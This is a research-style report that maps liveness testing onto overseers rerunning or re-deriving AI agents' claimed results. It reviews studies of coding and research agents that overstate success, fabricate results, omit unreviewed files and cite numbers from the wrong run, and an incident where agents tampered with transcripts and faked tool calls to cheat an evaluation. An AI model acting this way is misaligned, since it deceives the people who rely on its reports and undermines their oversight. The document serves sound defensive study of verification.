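# Requesting fresh evidence under controlled conditions as a check on deceptive AI agents

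## What a liveness test does and how the idea carries over to AI agents

A liveness test checks that a living person is in front of a camera or other sensor, rather than a photograph, a recording or a mask. For example, a bank that opens accounts over video may ask a caller to turn their head to the left. A photograph cannot do this, and an earlier recording is unlikely to show the right movement at the right moment. A person overseeing an AI system can check its work in a similar way. If the system reports that it has repaired a program and that the program's test suite (its collection of automatic checks) now passes, the overseer can copy the program to a separate machine and run the suite again. Like the bank, the overseer asks for new evidence produced on request instead of relying on the evidence already offered.

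No established literature connects liveness testing with requests for fresh evidence from AI agents. This report infers the connection from biometric standards and trials and from studies of AI agents, and the comparison holds better in some places than in others.

### Agents and their work reports

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes AI agents as language models with tools that let them read and change things outside themselves, such as company files, online services and websites. It surveys some 177,000 published tools, two thirds of them for software development. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes a system only if it can make consequential decisions without continuous user input and can break a broad goal into smaller ones. An agent may take a one-line request, edit a dozen files, run commands for an hour and return a summary.

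Few people follow the steps an AI agent takes. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already clicked through 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. They were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Since August 2026, an automatic classifier has by default reviewed each action in place of the user on most of its plans. Still, an overseer who does not read the steps has to rely on some other evidence.

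The evidence people have about an agent's work is mostly its work report, the agent's own account of what it did and found. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task, return later to a report and use it to decide what to review or accept. An agent that resumes the work in a new session depends on the same records. In one of the paper's cases, a user complained of missing tables in a database. The agent added some code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after the user objected, and found that its new routine threw away every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it reported, but it took a restart to show that its claim about the effect was false.

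Such cases are common enough that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists inaccurate self-reporting among seven recurring ways agents fail developers.

### Presentation attacks and the two kinds of error

A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead a biometric system by showing its sensor something false, such as a printed photograph, a tablet screen or a silicone mask. Liveness testing and related countermeasures are called presentation attack detection (PAD). Passive PAD only inspects the image or video the camera captured. Active PAD requires an action from the user or the hardware, such as a blink, a turn of the head or a flash of light from the device.

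An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system behind it, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that the phone or computer treats as a real camera. A check for paper edges or screen glare is of little use here, because nobody is holding anything up to a camera.

A detector can go wrong in two directions, and biometric testers count them separately. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system wrongly accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom it wrongly rejects as attackers. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a trial of 82 passive algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give both as formulas. Each algorithm assigns a presentation a score,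 higher for more suspicious, and the system rejects every score that reaches a threshold $T$. With $N$ genuine presentations scoring $b_i$ and $P$ attacks scoring $p_i$,

$$\text{BPCER}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(b_i-T),\qquad \text{APCER}(T)=1-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}H(p_i-T)$$

where $H$ is 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. All it does is count the scores at or above the threshold.

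A made-up example with ten genuine users and ten attacks, each scored from 0 to 100, shows the consequence. The genuine users score 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 30, 38, 45 and 62. The attacks score 28, 41, 55, 60, 68, 74, 80, 85, 90 and 96.

| Threshold | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Attacks accepted (APCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 65 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

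The detector is the same in every row. Because the two groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and the operator has to choose which one to tolerate more of. Ngan and colleagues expect an automatic border gate, where nearly everyone is honest and queues are disruptive, to keep false rejections low. A bank guarding accounts would accept more false rejections to keep attackers out. Reducing one error can sharply increase the other. Against one attack type that NIST did not disclose, the algorithm cyberlink-002 missed 13% of attacks at a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine images. At a threshold that missed 1% of attacks, it rejected 20.7% of genuine images.

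Those figures cover the inspection of evidence already collected. The trial excluded injection attacks and active PAD, which is more like rerunning an agent's tests.

### Freshness and the nonce

Computer security has an exact way of asking for something new. If a lock opens whenever it receives a validly signed message from a key card, an eavesdropper can record that message and play it back later to open the lock. Engineers call this a replay attack. A digital signature alone does not prevent it, because the recorded signature is still valid.

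The remedy is a challenge-response protocol. The lock first sends the card a nonce, typically a random number that it uses only once. The card combines the nonce with its secret key and returns the result, which the lock then checks. A recording of an earlier exchange fails because it answers a different nonce. Under the definition in NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms, a nonce must not repeat but may be predictable, and NIST elsewhere allows a timestamp or a sequence number. That would be too weak for a check on deception, because anyone who can predict the question can prepare the answer in advance. India's central bank addresses this problem in its rules for how banks identify customers. The Reserve Bank of India's *Amendment to the Master Direction (MD) on KYC* requires staff on video calls to vary the order or type of their questions to establish that the call is live and not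 a recording.

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the body that writes internet standards, deals with machines that have to give evidence about their own state. A matching nonce shows that the machine signed its statement after the nonce was created, but the measurements in the statement may be much older, such as values saved at startup. Nor does the nonce show that the responder is honest, because whoever holds the key can sign a false statement as quickly as a true one. For honesty, the IETF relies instead on isolation, which means that the part of the machine being examined must not be able to reach the part that takes the measurements.

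Agents' reports contain the same kind of stale evidence. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports a small experiment with computer networks that separates the freshness of evidence from the quality of the judging. A judge that looked only at the content of the evidence accepted all 27 dossiers that were stale, tampered with or from the wrong router. A fixed rule that checked origin and freshness rejected all 27. Nine of the dossiers dated from before a network fault. When the experimenters gave the content-only judge evidence from after the fault instead, it accepted none of the nine,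 so it could recognise a broken network when it had current evidence.

### Five working parts

Both the face check and the agent check break down into five parts: a trigger, a challenge, controlled conditions, a comparison and a decision.

| Part | Face check | Agent check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: which cases to challenge | Often every remote account opening | Claims that look suspicious, a random sample, or both |
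| Challenge: the request for new evidence | A movement or question the caller cannot foresee | A new run, a new derivation or a new answer |
| Controlled conditions: what the other side cannot alter | A real camera and an untouched connection | Inputs, machines, tools and records that the overseer sets |
| Comparison: new evidence against an expectation | The movement on screen against the one requested | The new result against the claimed one |
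| Decision: what follows | Accept, reject or pass to a human examiner | Accept the claim, reject it or investigate |

Deciding when to request fresh evidence matters more with AI agents than with bank customers. A head turn takes seconds, so a bank can ask every customer for one. Repeating a long experiment may take as much computing as the original did, so an overseer with a limited budget has to choose which experiments to repeat.

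The overseer has three main options for the challenge. Re-execution means running the agent's code, experiment or actions again in an environment the overseer controls. Re-derivation means reaching the claimed conclusion again from the original inputs, without using the first derivation. Regeneration means having a model produce its answer again, in a new context or with changed wording. Regeneration is the closest of the three to questioning a person on a video call, because the evidence still comes from a model, whereas in re-execution it comes from the overseer's machine.

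The test suite from the opening example is a rather weak challenge by this standard. The agent knew the tests while it was working and could have written code that does little more than pass them, though perhaps it could not foresee whether anyone would rerun them. Adding test cases that the agent has never seen makes the check more like a liveness test's unexpected request to turn one's head.

If an agent can edit the program that runs the tests, or the log where the results appear, it can fake a pass without any test having passed. This is the counterpart of an injection attack, in which a virtual camera supplies a face without a person. The overseer controls the conditions by using a separate machine, which is meant to prevent this tampering.

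Comparison is often harder than it sounds. The IETF lists several forms, including equality with a reference value, membership in a set of acceptable values, and a position within a range. The claim "all tests pass" requires equality. A claim that a new method improves accuracy by three points needs a range, because an honest repeat will rarely produce the same number. Someone has to decide how wide that range is, preferably before the run. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a procedure that checks agent-written research papers by executing their code. A reviewing agent first writes down the target claim, how it will run the code, what it expects to observe and when it will stop.

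The width of that range plays the same role as the threshold in the face check and affects two error rates. The missed-deception rate, the counterpart of APCER, is the share of challenged false claims that pass. The false-alarm rate, the counterpart of BPCER, is the share of challenged true claims that fail. Widening the range lets more false claims pass but fails fewer true ones. Neither rate includes claims that the trigger never selects.

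### Where the analogy is weakest

In a liveness test, the account holder either was at the camera or was not. Testers print the photographs and wear the masks themselves, so they know exactly which presentations were attacks. An honest customer does not present a photograph by accident.

Some false claims are accidental. The agent that failed to repair the database may have misread its own routine, not bothered to run it, or known that it did not work. Restarting the server produces the same errors in all three cases. Other records sometimes help distinguish between them. *AgentSWE* describes a case in which the model Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete and validated, with all its citations in order, one round after a judge had given the agent low scores and found no matching citations. That is harder to excuse than an untested file, but the model could still have failed to take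 the earlier feedback into account, and rerunning the research agent would not show whether it had.

Researchers have responded by defining what they measure more or less strictly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, say that an agent overclaims when its final response asserts work that its own transcript contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened, whether or not it intended to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the stricter notion of a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes to be false, and concedes that it is hard in general to say what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive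 Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts the same disagreement among philosophers, some of whom insist that deception must be intentional, while some also count leaving a person in a false belief by omission.

Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog to show why intent is hard to establish. The dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens doors. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary what the owner seems to believe and see whether the dog adjusts. Testing an AI system requires the same kind of experiment across many closely related situations, and a single challenge provides only one observation. Asking the model whether it lied leaves the same uncertainty about its intent.

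For many purposes, it does not matter why a claim is false. An overseer deciding whether to accept the database repair needs to know that the tables are missing, and the missed-deception rate, despite its name, counts every challenged false claim that passes, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Omissions are harder to handle, because a report that does not mention the unread files may contain no false statement to challenge.

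An agent's intent matters when an overseer wants to predict how well future challenges will work. An agent that means to deceive might prepare for a rerun by tailoring its code to the tests it expects, or by limiting its false claims to things that take a lot of work to check, while an agent that makes honest mistakes does nothing to prepare. A catch rate measured mostly on mistakes will therefore probably overstate how well the method catches deliberate false claims.

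## False claims in agents' reports and how suspicion is raised

Several studies from 2026 counted false claims in agents' work reports. The rates ranged from about a quarter to more than four fifths, largely because the researchers chose different settings and counted different things.

### How often reports are false

Yang and colleagues, who described the failed database repair, took their reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random, picked one work report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 that fitted their definition. One author labelled the claims in each report by comparing them with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another author checked the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records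 established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

The rate is lower when counted by claim. The researchers later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, and their published figures imply that 484 of the claims, about one in five, were unfaithful. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, which makes them early adopters working on public code, and the rate may be different for company code.

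In a second part of the study, Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims from cases in which a user objected to a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The tests had passed, but the agent had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request was tracking, so the requested change never reached the pull request. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version.

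A challenge has to test the outcome the agent claimed, which here means looking at the pull request. An overseer who reran the 225 tests would have seen them pass again without learning that the work had not been delivered.

The other disputed claims misreported an observation such as a count or a test result (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%) or credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%). Some claims fell into more than one group. Only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded were counted, so subtle errors are probably underrepresented.

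Resolving one of these cases took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, and the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude what users spent reading, thinking and typing between messages.

Smyth and colleagues studied a narrower question under controlled conditions, which was whether agents admit that they have not finished a task. Their OverclaimBench has five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Every task is short enough for each model to take in all the text at once, so no model had to skip a file. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

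The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. An AI judge then compared each final report with the list of untouched files. Agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent misled the reader, by false claim or by omission, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about partial work.

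The files contained planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but anyone reading those reports would have known to look further.

Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, and in 65.9% it did not mention the gap, without making that claim. Claude Opus 5 had no such omissions, but it falsely claimed a full review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. An overseer would have to think to ask which files the agent opened to catch Grok-4.6's omissions.

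OverclaimBench probably overstates the problem for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and tedious on purpose, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that each come with an automatic test of the result. In 26% of these runs, the agent fabricated success, using fake evidence to claim results or completion. Human annotators also marked the step after which each run never recovered. In 84% of the runs with fabrication, it began at or after that step, which suggests that agents fabricate to cover a failure and that the fabrication seldom causes it. The models date from 2025 (they include Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so current models may fabricate more or less often. The 26% also excludes the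 610 runs that succeeded.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The highest rate comes from research papers written by agents. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each attempted fifteen open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, ran their own experiments and wrote up the results. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, audited the integrity of all 135 papers, and 114 failed.

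The audit was strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. Of 2,376 checks, 469 failed, or about a fifth. Six of the nine agents had no papers pass, while one OpenAI agent passed with 11 of its 15. That agent appears to run on the same model as the judge, which is a reason to treat its result with caution.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined the published judgments and the agents' files to see whether the agents had invented their results. The agents' work almost never failed the criteria for overt cheating. It failed only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values, for example, but 52% of the checks that compared the paper with the code. In typical mismatches, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

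The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they excluded settings and extraction errors, 211 claims remained, and 53 of these lacked proper support. For 47 of the 53, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. After they weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, that share was 81%. One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the figure came from the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

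The remaining six numbers appeared nowhere in the files. The agent may not have invented even these, since some were quoted from earlier literature and others looked like the results of calculations it had never saved.

This finding undermines the most obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for the reported number. That search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. It also accepted 88% of decoys, values the researchers had altered to be wrong, because a large set of result files contains a match for almost any number. A rerun can fail in the same way. If the overseer repeats all the experiments and finds 0.9992 among the new results, the paper's claim is still false, so someone has to check which run produced that number.

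### Mistakes and lies

All of these studies measure false or unsupported claims, but they establish intent for very few of them. Yang and colleagues label claims without considering what the agent knew, and Smyth and colleagues do not consider intent either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the misplaced numbers look more like poor record-keeping than fraud, and compare them to the mostly inadvertent statistical errors in human research papers. The fabricated successes in the command-line runs are the hardest to explain as accidents, but the annotators of those runs also recorded only the agents' behaviour.

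*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, comes closer to measuring intent. It covers 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own use of coding agents. An AI judge looked for overselling, where an agent gives the user an overly favourable picture despite having an accurate one available. The judge marked a case as severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant, such as when an agent wrote in its reasoning that a claim was false but still made the claim to the user. A second model then argued against each severe verdict. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

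In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen questions came back with empty replies. The agent still wrote down specific choices that the user had supposedly made and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow.

Dividing 1.8% by 37.24% does not give the share of false reports that are lies, because one figure counts sessions and the other counts reports, and a case could be severe because of its consequences alone. The Transluce judge also had instructions to resolve any doubt in the agent's favour, so the count would miss a deception that left no trace in the transcript. In the same study, omissions were harder to catch than false statements, because the judge had to check the entire transcript to establish that something was missing.

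Deliberate deception is therefore probably much rarer in ordinary use than false claims in general, but nobody has a good estimate of how rare. It may also be harder to flag, because the methods for raising suspicion mostly look for mismatches between a report and other records, and an agent that intends to deceive has a reason to avoid leaving any.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

The most direct way to find grounds for suspicion is to look for claims in the agent's report that are not supported by the transcript, the log of everything the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. The model receives the complete report and the records that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the records and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. Its instructions draw on the types of error the researchers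 had found in the disputed cases.

The headline result is a macro-F1 score of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the same model when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. F1 combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall $R$ is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. The headline figure, macro-F1, is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, so the easier task of recognising faithful claims raises it.

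These percentages work out to 421 unfaithful claims flagged and 63 missed, with 42 faithful claims flagged by mistake. The false alarms do little harm if a challenge follows. In one of them, an agent had said that an installation command created a certain file, and FaithDetector objected that the agent had never checked for the file afterwards. An overseer could settle that in seconds by looking for the file. The 63 missed claims are more serious, because an overseer who relied on these flags would never challenge them.

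One weakness of the test is that the same team wrote the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. Another is that a transcript doesn't always show whether a change worked, as with the failed database repair.

Above all, the method assumes that the transcript is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The overseer must therefore also store the transcript where the agent cannot alter it.

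Raising suspicion while the agent is still working seems much harder. Zhao and colleagues had a model read unfinished transcripts and judge whether the run could still recover. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The task was to detect failure rather than false claims, but the two are related, since fabrication often follows failure.

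### Tracing each number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues designed a different trigger for numerical claims, which runs on each number in a paper. It uses no AI model, so anyone can rerun it and get the same answer.

1. It collects every entry in the agent's result files whose value rounds to the reported number, ignoring large dumps of raw data.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each entry. If $C$ is the set of words in the paper's sentence or table cell and $E$ is the set of words in the entry's label and file path, the score is

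$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

3. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys that differ from the real number only in the last digits. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the claim if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when a label is long enough to overlap with almost anything. One paper reported that a "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker did not certify the claim. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

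The annotators' labels for all 211 claims show how far to trust it:

| | Traceable to the right result | Not traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

A certificate is good evidence of where a number came from, since 78 of the 85 certified claims (92%) were traceable, but the experiment behind the number may still be flawed. Certified claims are also rarer in the papers than in the table, because the researchers deliberately oversampled them. After correcting for this, they estimate that the checker covers 23% of claims.

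The bottom row shows why an overseer must not read "not verified" as "false". Rejecting all 126 uncertified claims would catch 46 bad ones but also wrongly reject 80 good ones. Some of the good claims failed because they shared a sentence with several other numbers, which diluted the overlap in wording. Others came from dense grids of similar results, where a decoy matched just as well, and others failed because an unrelated log line matched better. A missing certificate is a reason to ask for more evidence, and the answer to that request should decide whether the claim stands.

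An AI model can narrow down the uncertified claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human annotators. It accepted 95% of the traceable claims, but also 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, compared with seven for the checker. Among the claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted the same 52, and 51 of those acceptances were correct. An overseer could reasonably accept claims that pass both methods without further checks and concentrate on the rest.

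### AI judges and what they see

Many overseers will ask another AI model whether a piece of work looks sound, but the answer depends a good deal on which model they ask. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown* and had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat the integrity audit with the original instructions and criteria. It passed 12 papers, while the original judge had passed six, and nobody established which judge was right. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because each judge agreed with itself on more than 90% of criteria when it regraded a paper.

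Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with openly available weights) in the same order, with OpenAI's the cleanest. This reduces the concern that the first judge favoured its own model. It also suggests that a judge is more useful for deciding where to look first than for certifying that a paper is honest.

Whether a judge notices false claims also depends on what it can see. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, collected 117 papers written by three agents. A reviewing system that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its average for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. AI reviewers that could also open the code and logs scored all three agents 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, though part of that drop may come from the change of reviewers.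 When the researchers checked the papers against the files themselves, they found mismatched results, undetectable from the manuscript alone, in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code.

Even a judge with full access tends to check only a few prominent numbers. The original judge in *Into the Unknown* applied about 2.4 criteria per paper to tracing numbers, and the agent opus-5.5 did well on them. The automatic checker could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers, against 63% for sol-5.6, which the judge rated about as highly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that opus-5.5 gets its headline figures right and is careless with the others. If so, an overseer who challenges only the headline claims would overrate the paper as a whole.

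### Cheap signals and random selection

Some signals that a report may be false take almost no effort to use. *AgentSWE* compared coding agents' final reports with their own records and found contradictions in 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and in 3 of 19 on agents tuned towards a target. All nine claimed completion, and no report that admitted a partial failure was contradicted. These numbers are small, but they are some reason to challenge unqualified claims of success first. Which agent wrote the report is also a strong signal, given the gap between 5% and 77% in the research papers.

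The length of a run is probably not informative. Longer runs had lower integrity scores in the research benchmark because the slower agents happened to be less reliable. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, the link disappeared.

An agent that knew about such rules could work around them, for example by adding a harmless admission to every report. Random selection avoids this weakness, but none of these studies tried it on agents, so the case for it is mostly inference. The nearest support comes from Yang and colleagues, who recommend checking reports routinely instead of waiting for suspicion, because unfaithful claims are common and the ones they studied were discovered only when a user objected. They also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

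Choosing claims to challenge at random is inefficient. In the data used to test FaithDetector, about one in five randomly chosen claims would be unfaithful, compared with nine in ten of those it flagged. But an overseer who challenged only flagged claims would never find the 63 unfaithful claims that the detector missed, or learn how many there were. Challenging a modest random sample of the unflagged claims would provide an estimate of that number. It would also mean that the agent could not safely assume any particular claim would go unchallenged.

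## How liveness tests perform in government trials

The US government has run three large trials of face liveness tests since 2023. NIST's trial covered only passive algorithms. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the other two, in 2024 and 2025, and had volunteers try active systems as well.

### NIST's test of passive algorithms

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms, which they received from 45 developers in early 2023, on stored images that the developers never saw. About 21,000 of the images showed genuine people and 20,000 showed attacks in nine categories. Descriptions of all the attacks were already public, so the developers could have built defences against them, but they did not know which ones NIST would use. NIST later named only the attacks that several developers could detect well and identified the others by number, which makes it harder to tune an algorithm to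 the test.

Detection rates varied greatly by type of attack. The table shows the share of impersonation attempts that got through when the threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine images. It covers one strong algorithm (idrnd-001, from the company ID R&D), the best single algorithm for each attack, and a combination of four algorithms.

| Attack | idrnd-001 | Best single algorithm | Four combined |
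|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or a tablet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 10% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 42% | 13% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 42% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Most algorithms did far worse than this. More than half of the 82 tested missed about 90% or more of type 1 attacks. For type 4, no algorithm could hold missed attacks to 1% without rejecting at least 20% of genuine images.

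A single miss rate for idrnd-001 would therefore mean little. If $m_k$ is its miss rate on attack type $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of attacks that are of that type, its overall rate is

$$\text{APCER}=\sum_k w_k\,m_k$$

idrnd-001 would miss about 16% of attacks if the six types in the table were equally common, and about 25% if they were mixed as in NIST's collection, where type 7 is by far the most common. It would miss almost no attacks from fraudsters who only hold up photographs, but 42% from fraudsters who had discovered type 4. Since attackers can choose their method, the miss rate for the worst type is usually the safer figure to plan with.

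The same is probably true of challenges to AI agents. A rerun that catches nearly every invented test result may still miss a number copied from the wrong experiment, so the share of deceptions missed would depend on how often the agent makes each kind of false claim.

The zeros in the table are also less certain than they appear. The algorithm stcon-001 missed none of the 207 images of silicone masks, and NIST gives the uncertainty as ±0 because it estimated uncertainty by resampling the scores it already had. Resampling a set with no misses always gives zero misses. If the true miss rate were $m$, the chance of catching 207 independent attacks in a row would be $(1-m)^{207}$, which is still 5% when $m$ is about 1.4%. A miss rate that high would therefore fit the data, and a somewhat higher one might as well, because several images of the same mask are not independent.

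Even the ranking of the algorithms depends on which error the operator limits. When NIST held missed type 1 attacks to 1%, iproov-000 ranked first, rejecting 6.9% of genuine images. When NIST held false rejections to 1%, the same algorithm detected no type 1 attacks. This is probably because iproov-000 could not process 1.6% of the genuine images, and NIST counted every such failure as a detected attack. Any threshold that detected attacks would therefore have rejected at least 1.6% of genuine images, which is above the limit. An overseer who reruns an agent's program needs a similar rule for programs that crash on the new machine. If every crash counted as a failed challenge, the false-alarm rate would be at least as high as the rate at which honest agents' programs crash.

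Photographs became harder to detect when NIST zoomed in until the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it were out of view. Error rates rose for every algorithm. Idemia's idemia-011, which had missed no ordinary photographs, missed 2.8% of the zoomed-in ones. Another algorithm that had missed none, alice-001, fell out of the top ten, which means it missed about 6% or more. Apparently these algorithms had relied partly on hands and edges, which an attacker can easily keep out of the picture.

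Ngan and colleagues combined four of the more accurate algorithms by adding up the scores they gave each image and applying one threshold to the total. The combination matched or beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack, and it cut missed type 1 attacks from 7% to 0.4%. The four algorithms must have made different mistakes, because adding four identical sets of scores would change nothing.

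However, combining the four algorithms takes more computing time, about 11 seconds per image by NIST's timings if they run one after another. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked algorithms that had done well on these same attacks. Combining algorithms did not help in every case. In a separate task, where the attacker wants to avoid recognition, a different combination missed 15% of the zoomed-in photographs, while the best single algorithm missed 6%.

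More evidence from the same moment helped less reliably. NIST had both a still image and a video for a small set of 79 impersonation attacks. With video instead of stills, the share of attacks missed fell from 9% to 3% for the algorithm stcon-000 but rose from 1% to 4% for kakao-001.

### The 2024 trial with live volunteers

Stored images cannot show whether a real person can turn their head when a phone tells them to. DHS tested this in 2024 in the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) at the Maryland Test Facility. About 660 volunteers took part and the testers carried out more than 1,200 attacks, according to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. DHS selected six active and 15 passive systems, which it considered broadly representative of the state of the art.

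Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* lists the official benchmarks. A system had to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users and accept fewer than 3% of attacks. Active systems also had to finish in under 30 seconds on average and satisfy more than 90% of users. Passive software had five seconds to run. DHS counted a non-response as an error when the user was genuine, but not when the system was under attack.

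No active system met the limit on false rejections. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, the best accepted 94% and the worst 41%. Passive systems did much better on this measure. The median passive system accepted every genuine user, and nine of the 15 met the limit, although the worst accepted only 62%.

The active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. DHS tested each active system on iPhones and Android phones, and older users had significantly higher rejection rates in ten of the 12 combinations of system and phone. DHS found no consistent difference by gender, race or skin tone. NIST had also found no consistent pattern by race or sex in its own test.

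Among the passive systems, only one or two of the 15 showed a significant difference for any demographic group. This suggests that the trouble came from the live interaction rather than from older faces being harder to judge. Some people may have had more difficulty with the instructions or the phone. Honest agents could fail challenges for similar reasons. A true result that depends on unusual hardware or a data source that has since changed would be hard to reproduce on request, and the overseer's false alarms would cluster on such work.

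The systems were better at stopping attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system let through 88% of attacks with printouts and screens, the simplest kind, though the median for those attacks was 2%. Ten of the 12 combinations of active system and phone met the official limit for the simplest class of attack, and six met it for the two more sophisticated classes.

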